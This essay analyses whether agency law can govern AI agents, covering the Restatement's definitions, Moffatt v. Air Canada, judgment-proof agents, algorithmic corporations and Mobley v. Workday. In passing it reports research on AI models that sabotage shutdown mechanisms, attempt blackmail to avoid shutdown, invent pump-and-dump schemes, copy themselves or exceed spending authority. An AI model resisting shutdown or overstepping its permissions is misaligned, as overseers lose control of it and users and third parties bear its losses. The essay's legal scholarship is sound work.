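# Why AI systems differ from human agents in agency law

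## What agency law requires and whether software can meet its definition

Agency law is the part of private law that deals with one person acting for another. Companies can act only through people, and individuals often act through brokers, lawyers and employees. The rules determine when the acts of a representative, called the agent, count as the acts of the person they represent, called the principal, and what the two owe each other. In common-law countries, judges made most of these rules. The standard American summary is the Restatement (Third) of Agency, published in 2006 by the American Law Institute, a private body of judges, practicing lawyers and scholars. A Restatement is not legislation, but American courts rely on it heavily.

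Computer scientists use the word "agent" differently. Seng and Tan (2021), in *Artificial Intelligence and Agents*, adopt the textbook definition of an agent as anything that perceives its environment and acts on it. The AI agents now on the market are programs that plan and carry out tasks with little human involvement. Kolt (2026), in *Governing AI Agents*, treats OpenAI's release of Operator in January 2025 as a turning point. Operator ordered groceries, reserved tables and booked flights by clicking through websites as a person would. A program that books flights does a travel agent's job but doesn't necessarily have a travel agent's legal position, and lawyers have argued for some thirty years over whether it could.

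### The definition, element by element

Section 1.01 of the official text, reproduced in the American Law Institute's *Restatement of Agency (Third) Excerpts* (2006), defines agency as a fiduciary relationship, meaning one that carries enforceable duties of loyalty, between two persons. The principal must show the other person that she wants him to act for her. In an exercise from Open Casebook's *Agency Law* (2025), a stranger who sees a shop's job advertisement, walks in and starts serving customers is not the shop's legal agent, because the shop never agreed to him in particular. The agent must consent and act on the principal's behalf, and she must have the right to control what he does, whether or not she uses it. DeMott's *Agency Law in Cyberspace* describes a case in which a sponsor gave $8,000 to a website operator but was not liable for his posts, because the sponsorship agreement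 gave it no say over what he published. The agent need not be paid, and two people can create an agency without knowing the legal term for it.

Once the relationship exists, the legal agent has actual authority, the power to change the principal's legal position by acts that he reasonably believes she wants. Apparent authority can extend that power to acts she did not want, if her own conduct led a third party reasonably to believe that he had her permission. The law generally treats her as knowing what he knows, if it is relevant to his duties. If he is her employee, she is liable for wrongs he commits within the scope of his employment, a rule called respondeat superior. He owes her a duty of loyalty, and *An Overview of Agency Doctrine* (DeMott and Tan, 2025) lists the limits it places on self-dealing, competing with her, acting for her opponents and using her property or information.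 He must also obey her lawful instructions. He remains liable to her for losses caused by his disobedience and to third parties for the wrongs he commits.

### A $600 limit and a $6,000 ticket

Suppose a user asks a human travel agent to book a flight for at most $600, and the agent buys a non-refundable $6,000 ticket in her name.

He had no actual authority, because nobody could reasonably believe that she wanted this. Open Casebook describes a similar case, in which an assistant who is given $5 to fetch a coffee charges a $12,000 espresso machine to the boss's account.

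Apparent authority depends on how the user's conduct looks to the airline. If she had told the airline that the travel agent handles all her bookings, or had paid for earlier tickets at similar prices without complaint, she would probably be bound despite her private $600 limit. In *Kidd v. Thomas A. Edison, Inc.* (1917), which DeMott recounts, a record company had allowed its representative to engage singers only on terms that tied their pay to each recital's takings. He engaged them on the trade's usual unconditional terms, and the court held the company to those. But the airline could not rely on the travel agent's word alone. In a 2006 case, a man bought $115,757.36 worth of scrap railcars with a cheque that bounced, and the seller sued the company whose domain name appeared in his email address. The court held that an email address is too little evidence of what its holder may buy.

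The travel agent ultimately bears the overspending whether or not he had apparent authority. If he had it, the user owes the airline $6,000 but can recover her loss from him, because he broke his duty under § 8.09 of the Restatement to stay within his authority and follow instructions. If he didn't, she owes nothing unless she chooses to adopt the purchase. Under § 6.10, anyone who purports to contract for another gives an implied warranty that he has the power to do so, and Ham notes in *Breach of Warranty of Authority* that this warranty arises automatically. The airline can therefore claim against the travel agent even if he acted in good faith.

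### Is a program a "person"?

The first obstacle to treating a program as an agent is that an agent must be a "person", which § 1.04(5) of the Restatement limits to individuals, governments, and organisations or other entities with legal capacity to hold rights and incur obligations. Comment e to that section excludes animals and inanimate objects. In one of its illustrations, a dog is trained to fetch beer from a shop that bills the owner later. The dog is not a legal agent, but the owner must pay because the owner bought the beer by means of the dog. The comment likewise treats computer programs as instrumentalities of the people who use them.

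The comment excludes software only "at present", and Powell bases an argument on that qualification in *Autonomous Systems as Legal Agents*. The notes to the comment rely on a 2000 article by Joseph Sommer, who reasoned that a programmed machine merely responds to its programming, owes no duties, has no interests and cannot be sued. Powell replies that this describes automation, meaning fixed routines in predictable settings, whereas autonomous systems cope with events that nobody planned for. Powell concludes that the reason for the exclusion no longer applies to such systems and that the law should recognise them as persons.

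The difficulty with Powell's argument is that § 1.04(5) contains no test of sophistication. A shell company with no staff and no thoughts qualifies as a person, while a dog with purposes of its own does not, because legislatures and courts have conferred legal capacity on the company and not on the dog. A program does not acquire that capacity by becoming more sophisticated.

Deborah DeMott, the Reporter responsible for drafting the Restatement, defended the exclusion again in *When Agentic AI Met the Common Law of Agency* (2026). In a review of that article, *A Warning on Agentic AI* (2026), Mik writes that DeMott classes agentic AI as an instrumentality that one party builds and another uses, and as the legal agent of neither, even though it can work unsupervised. Two decades earlier, DeMott had drawn the practical consequence that a program's user is responsible for its malfunctions, just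 as with a faulty fax machine, even if nobody foresaw the fault. An employer may escape liability when an employee goes off on a "frolic" of his own, but a program's malfunction never counts as a frolic.

Others have reached the same result. Kleinberger (2011) teaches it to students as an unqualified rule. Adrian McCullagh, in an abstract posted on Legal Theory Blog (*McCullagh on Silicon Agents*, 2026), reaches it under British, Australian and American law, because an AI system without legal personality cannot assent, take on fiduciary obligations or hold property. Seng and Tan (2021) give two grounds. One is that programs always stay within performance measures set by humans and so make no truly autonomous decisions. *The Phantom Agent* (Gervais and Nay, 2026) cites experiments that weaken this argument, in which AI agents persisted in goals and developed their own strategies. The other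 ground doesn't depend on what the software can do. Someone must be liable on the warranty of authority. If the airline could enforce it against the user as the program's owner, she would be both principal and agent. If the airline could enforce it against the developer, the developer would become the user's travel agent.

If the program is the user's instrumentality, she bought the $6,000 ticket herself, and the $600 limit was a setting on her own tool. She would then have to rely on ordinary contract law, chiefly the rules on mistake. Seng and Tan cite two Singapore cases with different outcomes. In one, buyers ordered commercial laser printers from a website at absurdly low prices, and the court found contracts but set them aside for mistake. In the other, a firm kept the cryptocurrency that its trading program had bought at erroneous rates. An airline that sells a $6,000 seat at its normal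 price has no reason to suspect an error, so the user would most likely have to pay. She also could not recover her loss from the program, as she might from a human travel agent, because the program has no assets.

Shawn Bayern proposed using a company as the legal person that agency law requires. He argued in 2015 that American statutes on limited liability companies are flexible enough for someone to set up a company, bind it by its operating agreement to do as a program directs, and then leave it with no human members. The company is a legal person and can be a legal agent, but the program is still only its instrument. Powell favours the idea as a second best but concedes that any state legislature could block it by amending its statute. Shruti Rajagopalan raises a deeper objection in an abstract quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Governing agentic AI* (2026). Nonhuman legal persons, from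 the Roman *universitas* to the corporation and the Hindu idol, have always acted through human officeholders whom the law can find, question and replace, and a company with nobody in it has no such officeholders.

### Can a program consent?

Anthony Bellia's *Contracting with Electronic Agents* (2001) raises the separate objection that agency is a consensual relationship and a program cannot consent. There are better replies to this objection. Section 1.01 is satisfied if the agent "manifests assent or otherwise consents", and courts routinely infer consent from behaviour. Singapore Law Watch's *Law of Agency* describes agencies that arise from the parties' conduct alone, even where the parties had disclaimed an agency. If a human shows consent by doing the job, a program that does the job shows the same outward signs. Gervais and Nay extend the point to legal intent in general. In their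 account, courts infer, impute and sometimes invent intent in order to allocate blame and risk, and it was never a report on anyone's inner states.

However, performing a task is evidence of consent only if the performer could have declined. A vending machine performs a task, but it doesn't consent to it because it can't decline. An agent also takes on legal duties by consenting, whereas a program that "consents" takes on no duties that a court could enforce.

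A further reply, that agency sometimes arises without consent, gives little support for treating software as an agent. The old example is agency of necessity, which allows a ship's master who cannot reach the owners of a perishable cargo to sell it for them in an emergency. The emergency excuses the principal's assent, but the master is still a person who has chosen to act.

Samir Chopra and Laurence White make the most developed case for treating programs as legal agents in *A Legal Theory for Autonomous Artificial Agents* (2011). John Fischer had made a similar proposal for computers in sales law in 1997. Chopra and White argue that a program could hold authority from its operator without being a legal person, because a legal agent needs very little legal capacity. A child, for example, can bind a parent to a contract that would not bind the child. Seng and Tan respond that even the child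 must understand enough to agree to be an agent and to do the act.

They also doubt that the move is needed. One reason for it was to hold users to the contracts their programs make, but courts achieved that long ago without agency law. An American court found a contract of sale in the use of a coin-operated gas dispenser in 1933, and an English court later did the same for a car park ticket machine. Chopra and White also wanted to protect users from program behaviour they never planned, and here the two approaches give different results. If the program were a legal agent, a purchase above the user's $600 limit would not bind her unless she had made the program appear to have wider authority. If she had not, the airline would bear the loss, and its warranty claim would be against the software.

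Later work by Matthew Scherer (2018) and Anat Lior applies agency principles to liability for harm. Scherer proposes using them for autonomous systems generally, while Lior's *AI Entities as AI Agents* (2020) reasons by analogy with respondeat superior. Gervais and Nay give the newest version. They separate three questions that the debate tends to conflate: what status an AI system has, who its conduct is attributed to, and how to govern it. They treat the system as a non-person and attribute its acts to identifiable human principals through agency, respondeat superior, electronic contracting statutes and the rules that attribute conduct to corporations. This approach handles relations between principals and third parties well, but it offers less on the relationship between principal and agent, because a non-person owes no loyalty and pays no compensation for disobedience.

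### Two doctrines that might apply to a tool

Mik reports that DeMott still sees a possible use for the agency doctrine of apparent authority where a business holds out a "non-person tool" to the public. Customers cannot see the tool's instructions or tell whether it is working properly, and the doctrine would hold the business to the authority the tool seemed to have. The wording of § 2.03 leaves some room for this, since it covers "an agent or other actor".

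*The Bot Gave Away the Store* applies the doctrine to a small dispute. A shop's chatbot, which had no permission to grant discounts, gave a customer a discount code. The customer paid a deposit on a large order and wrote the code in the comments, and the owner then cancelled the order and refunded the deposit. Apparent authority depends on what the business led customers to believe, not on whether the bot had permission. The customer would still need more than the bot's own promise, because under the Ninth Circuit's model jury instruction *Apparent Agency*, apparent agency can never arise solely from the acts of the alleged agent. Installing the bot as the official customer-service channel would be the business's own act, and it gives customers much more reason to believe the bot has authority than an email address does.

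Mik makes two objections. First, if the AI agent is a tool, its user is already liable, so no further doctrine is needed. Second, apparent authority presupposes that the third party sees two entities, a principal and someone acting for it, but a shopper dealing with Amazon's bot probably sees only Amazon. The problem gets worse when the software runs unseen in the background or deals with another AI agent. For contracts, the first objection looks right to the extent that courts treat a bot's words as the company's own. The strength of the second depends on the facts. A supplier who haggles for a week with a named AI purchasing assistant may well think of it as the buyer's representative. In the ticket case, Mik is plainly right, because a program that logs in to the airline's website under the user's account looks like the user to the airline.

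DeMott's other candidate is imputed knowledge, the rule that treats a principal as knowing what her legal agent knows. If the travel agent has read the fare conditions, the user cannot claim to the airline that she didn't know the ticket was non-refundable. DeMott suggests that a similar rule for AI could "simplify litigation", because outsiders struggle to show what happened inside an opaque system. She also counts it among the hazards of calling these systems legal agents, and Mik emphasizes this hazard. A deployer might have to answer for everything the system had processed or could have inferred. Mik argues that the doctrine concerns what humans know, and that whatever a neural network stores in its weights (the numbers that training adjusts) is hard to extract and may not count as knowledge.

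That objection is strong against imputing the contents of the weights, but weaker against imputing the pages and messages that an AI agent opened during the task, which its operator can log. A court could treat the user as knowing the fare conditions on the screen without also treating the user as knowing what is in the weights.

### Moffatt v. Air Canada

The best-known case on these questions, worth $650.88, began in November 2022, when Jake Moffatt's grandmother died and he asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about bereavement fares. It told him he could buy a regular ticket and claim the reduced fare after travelling. DWW's *BC Tribunal Finds Air Canada Liable for Inaccurate Advice* recounts that the same answer linked to a page that contradicted it. Air Canada refused the refund but, according to Business Law Today, admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words". Moffatt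 took the claim to British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which handles small disputes.

The airline argued that it could not be liable for information provided by its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. The tribunal took this to mean that the chatbot was a "separate legal entity" responsible for its own actions, and called the argument remarkable. The argument would have been weak for a human clerk too, because employers are liable for careless statements their staff make at work.

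In February 2024 the tribunal found for Moffatt without relying on agency law. The chatbot was part of Air Canada's website. Lerners, a Canadian law firm, lists the elements of negligent misrepresentation that the tribunal found: a duty of care, an untrue or misleading statement, negligence in making it, reliance and loss. None of these requires a second person between the airline and its customer. The case illustrates Mik's point about perception, and the tribunal's reasoning is consistent with the Restatement's view of programs as instrumentalities.

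The decision supports little beyond that. Hedley (2024) called it low-level and only superficially reasoned in a post to an academic mailing list, *Moffatt v. Air Canada, 2024 BCCRT 149*. It also rests on negligence. If Air Canada had tested its chatbot carefully and the error had still occurred, Moffatt would have needed another theory, possibly apparent authority. The chatbot also only provided information. A program that spends its user's money raises the converse problem, in which the person who deployed the program complains.

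### Agency law as a lens

Some of the most cited work on AI agents uses agency law to analyze them without claiming that it applies to them. Kolt uses it, together with the economic theory of delegation, to identify three problems: the AI agent has information its user lacks, has discretion she cannot fully specify, and may serve interests other than hers. Mik's earlier review in Jotwell stresses that Kolt treats agency law as an analytic lens and sets aside its direct application. Desai and Riedl (2026), in *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents*, explicitly reject applying it directly. They use the law to specify which harms to avoid, then look for engineering that prevents them, above all in APIs, the interfaces through which one program asks another to do something. In the ticket case, the payment interface would enforce the $600 limit by refusing a $6,000 charge. By contrast, Chopra and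 White and those who follow them, Lior, and Gervais and Nay want courts to decide cases using agency doctrine. Lee (2025), in *AI Agents' Shadow Principals*, wants this too, but only after considerable changes to the doctrine.

A hard spending limit would prevent this loss, and for routine purchases it may be more useful than any legal doctrine. But it does not settle who pays when a program does damage within its permissions. *Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, 2026) observes that current protocols can establish that an AI agent had technical authorisation to act, but not who bears legal responsibility for the act. Kolt also doubts the usual legal answers of incentives, monitoring and enforcement, which keep human agents in line largely because those agents have something to lose.

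## An agent with no assets that cannot be sued or deterred

A human travel agent who wastes a client's money can lose his savings, his licence and his customers, but an AI agent can lose none of these. This difference underlies three objections to using agency law, which critics often present as one. An AI agent has no legal capacity, so nobody can sue it. It owns nothing, so a judgment against it would be worthless. And a penalty may have no effect on what it does.

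These problems also occur separately. A client can sue a bankrupt broker but will collect nothing. A state with sovereign immunity has plenty of money, but nobody can sue it without its consent. A rich man who doesn't care about money can be sued and can pay, but the threat of a fine won't make him careful. A remedy for one problem may not solve the others. For example, making an AI agent a legal person would allow people to sue it but would not give it any assets.

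### The ticket again, bought by software

When the human travel agent bought the $6,000 ticket, he ultimately bore the loss, because either the user or the airline had a claim against him.

Suppose a program bought the ticket, and assume for the sake of argument that it counts as a legal agent. The rules on apparent authority still determine whether the user or the airline bears the loss, but neither can recover it from the agent that caused it. If the program had apparent authority, the user must pay $6,000, which is $5,400 over her limit, and bear the loss unless she has a claim against the developer or deployer. If it did not, the airline has no contract with her and loses $2,000 if it resells the seat for $4,000.

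Being able to sue an agent can help a victim even when the agent has no money, because someone else may pay the damages. *Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues, 2025) gives the hypothetical example of a prisoner who needs daily medicine to save his eyesight. To punish him for disrespect, the warden forges a doctor's note that stops the medicine, and his sight is permanently damaged. The state is immune from suit, but the prisoner can sue a human warden under a federal civil rights statute, and the state will probably pay the damages on her behalf. If an AI warden does the same thing, the statute doesn't apply, because the AI is not a "person". The state then has no liability to cover, and the prisoner gets nothing, assuming no human official was at fault.

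### What a penalty is worth to someone who cannot pay it

A person is judgment-proof if they have too few assets to pay an award. If an agent faces a 10% chance of having to pay $100,000, its expected loss is 10% of the award or of its assets, whichever is smaller. That is $10,000 for an agent that can pay in full, $500 for one that owns $5,000, and zero for one with no assets.

Suppose a $2,000 safety check would remove the risk. The check is well worth making because it prevents an expected $10,000 of harm. But the agent with $5,000 would spend $2,000 to save an expected $500. On these figures, an agent needs at least $20,000 before the check saves it as much as it costs.

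Many human employees are judgment-proof too, meaning they have too little money to pay a damages award. This is manageable partly because agency law makes their employers pay, and partly because a poor employee can still lose his job or go to prison.

Kolt also quotes Mark Lemley and Bryan Casey, who write that "robots don't necessarily care about money." A machine pursues whatever objective its designers gave it, so a penalty deters it only if that objective accounts for the penalty. An AI agent with $100,000 in the bank could pay a damages award of that size and still ignore the risk of incurring one.

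### Incentives, monitoring and enforcement

Kolt extends this argument to the main tools that principals use to control agents. Commissions, profit shares and fines all work through the agent's self-interest, which an AI agent arguably lacks. These tools are also meant to correct bad motives, such as those of a chief executive who enriches himself at the shareholders' expense, but AI agents often fail because they lack competence. For example, a customer-service bot may misstate company policy when asked an unfamiliar question, and a bonus would not correct its answer.

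That distinction is useful, but it proves less than it seems to. Liability also makes people more competent. A broker who fears a negligence claim double-checks prices and turns down work he can't do. An AI agent that misreads a fare won't arrange its own retraining, but its developer can retrain it. This is therefore a reason not to penalise the AI agent, but hardly a reason to spare the developer.

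Not all failures by AI agents come from incompetence. *How to Count AIs* (Arbel, Goldstein and Salib, 2026) cites simulations in which leading models attempted blackmail to avoid being shut down, and a study in which trading agents developed "pump-and-dump" schemes, inflating a share's price before selling it, without being asked to.

Monitoring is expensive when AI agents work faster than people can follow, and partly self-defeating, because a user who checks every step might as well do the job herself. Other AI systems can do the checking, but Kolt warns that they can fail in the same ways. But he accepts that developers can make AI agents keep detailed records of what they do, and can run experiments on them that would be impossible with people. In the ticket case, a good log might show where the program stopped applying the $600 limit, while a human travel agent might never admit what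 happened.

That leaves enforcement after the event. A principal can dismiss a human agent, a court can punish him, and other people can refuse to deal with him. Only dismissal has an obvious equivalent for software, and Kolt doubts even that, because switching off an AI agent may cause losses in a high-stakes setting and the AI agent may resist. Arbel and colleagues describe a 2025 Palisade Research experiment in which OpenAI's o3 model sabotaged its shutdown mechanism in 79 of 100 initial runs. Uninstalling a booking assistant is normally much easier and prevents another $6,000 purchase, but the prospect of being uninstalled did nothing to discourage the assistant from making the first one.

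Cheong, Hua and colleagues (2026) argue in *AI Agents Are Not Ready to be Agents* that agency law relies on an agent's self-interest to keep him loyal, since a disloyal agent can lose his income, reputation and freedom. An AI agent is constrained only by the rules that other people impose through training, safety filters and prompts. In their view, the duty of care therefore becomes a design specification that somebody has to write in advance, rather than a standard for judging the agent's decisions.

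### Oliver's dilemma

One response is to build an AI agent that cares about its own money. The philosopher Matthew Oliver, whom Kolt also quotes, objects that this would create "the very conflicts of interest that agency law tries to solve." A booking program that kept its earnings would have a reason to favour whichever airline paid it the highest commission. Kolt adds that imprisonment raises a parallel problem, because an AI agent that valued its freedom would have a reason to resist being switched off.

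Oliver's argument shows that deterrence has a drawback, which is hardly worth accepting if something else can prevent misconduct by the AI agent. It doesn't show that a self-interested AI agent would be worse than a human one, because human agents have the same conflict of interest and people hire them anyway.

Under a narrower design, the AI agent would count its principal's legal losses as a cost but have no money of its own. This avoids Oliver's conflict but creates what O'Keefe and colleagues call an "AI henchman", which is loyal to its principal and obeys the law only when breaking it would cost her more than she gains. With a 10% chance of a $100,000 award, it would commit any wrong worth more than $10,000 to her. If it hid its wrongdoing well enough to cut that chance to 1%, it would commit any wrong worth more than $1,000 to her.

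### Obedience without fear

O'Keefe and colleagues propose designing AI agents to refuse illegal acts whatever the odds of getting caught. They borrow from the legal philosopher H.L.A. Hart, who distinguished accepting a rule as a guide to conduct from merely predicting punishment. Their AI agents would have legal duties without legal rights, and so would not be legal persons. They write that if a knife could tell that someone was about to use it for murder and could retract its blade, it would be reasonable to require it to do so, even though nobody blames an ordinary knife for a stabbing. In high-stakes uses, especially in government, anyone deploying an AI agent would first have to show that it follows the law.

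Designing AI agents to refuse to break the law is a good answer to Lemley and Casey, because a system that reliably refuses needs no penalty. It is less clear what placing a legal duty on the agent itself adds, because an agent that breaks the duty still cannot be fined. In practice, the duty would serve as a standard for the humans who build and deploy the system, and O'Keefe and colleagues want to hold those humans to it.

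They also concede that AI agents will not follow the law by default. Current training methods don't strongly guarantee that they will, and some customers will prefer agents that break the law for them, because every legal constraint limits what an AI agent can do for its user. Cheong and colleagues point to research showing that people bypassed the safeguards on deployed systems at fairly low cost.

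Even a reliably law-abiding AI agent would not solve the ticket case. The laws that O'Keefe and colleagues consider most important are criminal law, constitutional law and basic tort law, and buying an expensive ticket breaks none of them. Obeying the law also doesn't compensate anyone for an honest mistake. O'Keefe and colleagues intend their proposal to complement liability, not replace it.

### Liability for the people behind the system

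Developers, deployers and users can be sued, usually have assets and respond to penalties. Arbel and colleagues describe an influential body of scholarship that treats how to divide rights and duties among human beings as the only important question. They associate it with Jack Balkin and cite his 2024 article with Ian Ayres, *The Law of AI Is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions*. On this view, it doesn't matter that a fine cannot deter the software. A travel service that had to reimburse every overspend would soon test whether its program respected spending limits. Concern for reputation can have the same effect. Kolt notes an argument by Assaf Jacob and Roy Shapira that AI producers may be very sensitive to bad publicity and could train their systems accordingly.

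Cheong and colleagues see two obstacles. The first is that proof is difficult, because many firms contribute to an AI agent's behaviour and an outsider often can't tell carelessness from a deliberate trade-off. The second is that respondeat superior relies on a scope-of-employment test that courts have developed around human failings. Drunkenness on the job, for example, can fall within the scope of employment for sailors but not for truck drivers. They conclude that the test does not fit AI agents, because AI agents don't drink or run personal errands.

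The second obstacle looks smaller than Cheong and colleagues suggest. If an AI agent has no private life, a court has less reason to find that it was acting outside its job, so the employer's liability becomes broader and simpler. Some cases would still be hard, such as when a stranger hijacks the agent. They themselves accept the idea behind the doctrine, that liability should fall on whoever can best manage the risk.

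Arbel and colleagues raise the stronger objection that the responsible human may be abroad, dead, insolvent or impossible to find. Even a solvent and careful one can't foresee or supervise everything an AI agent does, since the point of delegating is to avoid having to. They compare this to a case where a Walmart employee goes on a murderous rampage and the law can hold only Walmart liable. That would be perverse, because the employee knows his own plans and can prevent the killings by not committing them.

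The comparison works only if an AI agent responds to penalties as the employee might. It also understates the effect of holding humans liable. A firm that must pay for every accident has a reason to use fewer AI agents or buy safer ones, even if it could not have prevented any particular accident, and its payments compensate the victims. This reply is therefore convincing where a solvent firm is liable for the system, and much weaker where the only human who could be held liable is a user with no money.

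### Companies run by AI

As Kolt notes, Lawrence Solum pointed out in 1992 that corporations pose a similar problem for punishment, since they have no bodies to imprison and no feelings to hurt. Fines can still influence them, so deterrence doesn't require a body or emotions. But unlike an AI agent on its own, a corporation has money to lose, and human managers and shareholders who mind losing it.

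Arbel and colleagues propose giving AI systems assets through an "A-corp", short for algorithmic corporation, a company that AI systems would run and identifiable humans would own. It could hold property, make contracts and be sued, and its owners would normally risk only what they had put into it. Unlike Shawn Bayern's company with no human members, it would always have a registered owner whom a court could find. Its every act would carry a digital signature, and the AI system in charge could issue limited credentials to others, such as one that allows purchases of up to $100.

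The signatures are meant to identify which AI acted, which has to be known before anyone can assign liability. In an example set in 2030, someone lets an AI assistant improve a slow home internet connection. The assistant makes seventeen copies of itself, consults another company's model and brings in several small open-source models. Three months later, FBI agents arrive because the home network has been using a defence contractor's connection. The open-source models are no longer running, and nobody can say where the copy that approved the connection came from.

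Arbel and colleagues distinguish "thin" identification, which links the act to a responsible human, from "thick" identification, which picks out the AI agent itself, meaning whatever collection of software pursues a single stable set of goals. They use identical twins, Anna and Betty, to show why identification matters. If Anna gets the blame for everything Betty does, and Betty doesn't care about Anna, punishment will never deter Betty. AI agents are hard even to count, because seventeen copies working towards one goal may amount to a single agent, while two copies with different instructions may be rivals.

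The A-corp is supposed to settle this without a philosophical test. An AI agent needs money and computing power to pursue any goal, so the AI system that controls the company has a reason to share control only with systems that have the same goal. Companies that share control carelessly will waste their assets and fail. Arbel and colleagues expect the surviving companies to behave like single agents with assets to lose.

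In the ticket case, a travel service might own an A-corp with $5,000 in it. The user or the airline could then sue the A-corp and collect up to $5,000. But if the user owned the A-corp, suing it would only recover her own money. A credential limited to $600 would have blocked the purchase, but an ordinary spending limit would do the same without a new kind of company.

The judgment-proof problem also applies to A-corps. An A-corp with $5,000 still expects to lose only $500 from a 10% chance of a $100,000 award, and limited liability encourages its owners to invest as little as possible. Arbel and colleagues reply that courts can make owners pay personally when a company is badly underfunded, and that the law could extend owners' liability if experience showed a need. Businesses could also refuse to deal with a poorly funded A-corp. A pedestrian hit by an AI-operated vehicle has no such choice,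 which is one reason they think registration should eventually be compulsory. With registration, the pedestrian would know whom to sue, but the company would not have any more money to pay damages. Compulsory insurance might cover them.

Oliver's dilemma also applies to A-corps. Arbel and colleagues acknowledge that an A-corp's AI managers may have goals its owner doesn't share. The owner might respond by withdrawing the money, which would remove the deterrent. Or the owner might let the managers spend some of the company's assets on their own goals, as a kind of salary. That gives the managers a personal stake in the company's money, which is the conflict of interest Oliver warned about.

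The A-corp works only if AI agents respond to legal penalties. Arbel and colleagues argue that they will, because agents already change their plans when they meet costs and obstacles. They invite sceptics to try an online simulation in which language models face changing legal incentives, but their article reports no figures from it. The Palisade experiment offers some indirect evidence. Models that already resisted shutdown resisted more when told that they would never run again afterwards. However, o3 also resisted less when told to let "the machine" be shut down rather than "yourself", so its behaviour depended partly on wording.

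A threat of shutdown during a task also differs from a lawsuit that arrives months later, when the copy that acted may no longer exist. A better test would vary the size of a fine, the chance of having to pay it and who pays, then check whether the model's choices tracked the expected cost. If a model avoided only the fines that its user had to pay, it would be acting like a henchman, and giving it a company of its own would not make it more careful.

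## Control when behaviour is opaque and several parties direct it

Agency law holds a principal responsible for a legal agent largely because the principal can tell the agent what to do. That reason looks weaker for an AI agent, because its user cannot follow how it reaches a decision and shares control of it with the companies that built and deployed it. How much this matters depends on the rule, because agency law uses control in three separate tests that critics often treat as one.

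### Three tests of control

The right of control in § 1.01 of the Restatement determines whether someone is a legal agent. The requirement is modest, and the principal need not understand how the agent does the job. A client has this right over a lawyer, for example, without being able to observe the lawyer's reasoning. An AI system's opacity therefore doesn't remove the right of control, but it makes the right less useful because a user who can't foresee a mistake won't know when to step in.

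Under the stricter test in Section 7.07, a legal agent is an employee only if the principal controls, or has the right to control, the "manner and means" of his work. Respondeat superior applies to employees, but a principal is generally not liable for the wrongs of an independent contractor, who agrees to produce a result and chooses his own methods. Most AI agents look like contractors on this test, since the user sets a goal and the software picks the steps. *Acting with AI* (Yao, 2026) draws that conclusion and proposes shifting liability to the developer or deployer that gave the software so much freedom.

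However, § 7.07 also counts a right of control that the principal never uses. A user could tell a booking program which websites to visit and in what order, and it would normally comply. But she can't control the model's weights or the hidden instructions that affect how it interprets her request. If anyone has the right to control those, it is the developer and the deployer, so they are better candidates for the role of employer.

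One of Yao's cases shows why it helps to separate the test for liability for wrongs from the test for whether an agent can bind its principal to a contract. Sebastian Heyneman asked an AI agent to arrange a talk, or at least some meetings, at the World Economic Forum in Davos. While he slept, it agreed to a sponsorship costing 24,000 Swiss francs, about $31,000. He said he couldn't pay, the organisers threatened to bar him, and he eventually paid nearly €4,000 to attend. Yao applies the contractor test and would not hold Heyneman automatically liable, because he never controlled how the agent did the work. But the distinction between employees and contractors concerns liability for wrongs such as negligence. A contractor with authority can bind his principal to a contract just as an employee can. Whether Heyneman owed the money would depend on what the organisers had reason to believe about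 the agent's authority or, if the program was only his tool, on ordinary contract law.

Scope of employment matters only once someone is an employee. Under § 7.07(2), the employer escapes liability if the employee was pursuing an independent course of conduct that he did not intend to serve any purpose of the employer. Autonomy causes the most trouble for this test because the test depends on intention. The objection from Cheong and colleagues, that courts developed the test around human failings, is also strongest here. A delivery driver who crosses town to see a friend has a purpose of his own, but an AI agent that strays from its task may have no purpose except a distorted version of the one its user gave it.

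Yao would have courts look at logs instead of intentions. They would check whether the user had set a goal, whether a recorded chain of steps connects that goal to the harmful act, whether the act fell within the software's permissions, and whether the software crossed a high-risk threshold without asking permission. If no chain connects the act to the goal, Yao calls the act a "computational frolic" and would release the user and hold the developer strictly liable for a defective product. DeMott takes the contrary view that a malfunction is never a frolic. Her rule is better for a victim who can identify only the user, while Yao's is fairer to a user who did nothing careless. Neither rule follows from the idea of control, which doesn't settle who should pay when control fails.

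### Mobley v. Workday

The leading American case on control and AI is about hiring. Chang (2026) recounts in *Algorithm as Agent* that Derek Mobley, a Black man over forty with a disability, applied for more than a hundred jobs at companies that screened applicants through Workday's software. All of them rejected him, often within minutes. In February 2023 he sued Workday but none of the employers. The federal statutes on employment discrimination define an employer to include "any agent" of an employer, and Mobley argued that Workday was such an agent.

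In July 2024 Judge Rita Lin dismissed Mobley's claims of intentional discrimination but allowed his claims of disparate impact, which allege that the screening fell more heavily on protected groups, whether or not anyone intended it. She reasoned that Workday's software was "participating in the decisionmaking process" by recommending some candidates and rejecting others, rather than applying the employers' criteria by rote. By contrast, a company that sold a spreadsheet would not become an agent just because an employer used it to filter out everyone over forty. At that stage a judge assumes the plaintiff's factual allegations are true, so the order established only that Mobley had a case to argue.

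In May 2025 Lin gave preliminary approval to a nationwide collective for the age claim, so other applicants could receive notice and join. Workday had disclosed that its software processed about 1.1 billion applications in the relevant period, and Chang suggests that the collective could be the largest ever certified. One person may have submitted many of those applications, though, and far fewer people have joined. Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) puts the number at more than 15,000.

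The case was still undecided in late 2026, and no court had found that Workday is an agent or that its software discriminates. *Workday AI bias case moves forward, putting HR hiring tools on notice* (Sellers, 2026) reports that in June the judge again refused to dismiss claims against Workday. On 10 November Workday, calling itself "a software vendor that made none of the decisions they challenge", asked the judge to break up the age collective and to refuse further classes based on race, sex, age and disability. *AI Hiring Bias Case Targets 15,000 Workday Claims* (Mills, 2026) says that the hearing on the age collective is due on 9 March 2027 and that a win for Workday would leave the applicants to sue individually.

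The alleged agent is Workday, a company with legal personhood and assets. It signs contracts with employers, and applicants can sue it, so nobody has to decide whether a program can consent or owe duties. A victory for Mobley would show that a software company can be the legal agent of its customers, but it would not change the software's own status under the Restatement. Chang assumes for most of the essay that the algorithm is not the agent, and nothing in the argument requires the closing claim that "The algorithm was always the agent".

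### Is an unused right of control enough?

Employers who use Workday can't inspect its scoring rules or supervise them in real time, but Chang argues that they still control Workday. The discrimination statutes don't define "agent", and the Supreme Court held in *Nationwide v. Darden* (1992) that undefined terms of this kind carry their common-law meaning, for which Chang turns to § 1.01. Comment c to that section adds that someone can be an agent even if the principal has no right to control the agent's professional judgment, and that a principal who fails to use her right of control does not lose it. Chang considers it enough that employers can end the contract, switch off or reconfigure features, audit the results and override individual rejections.

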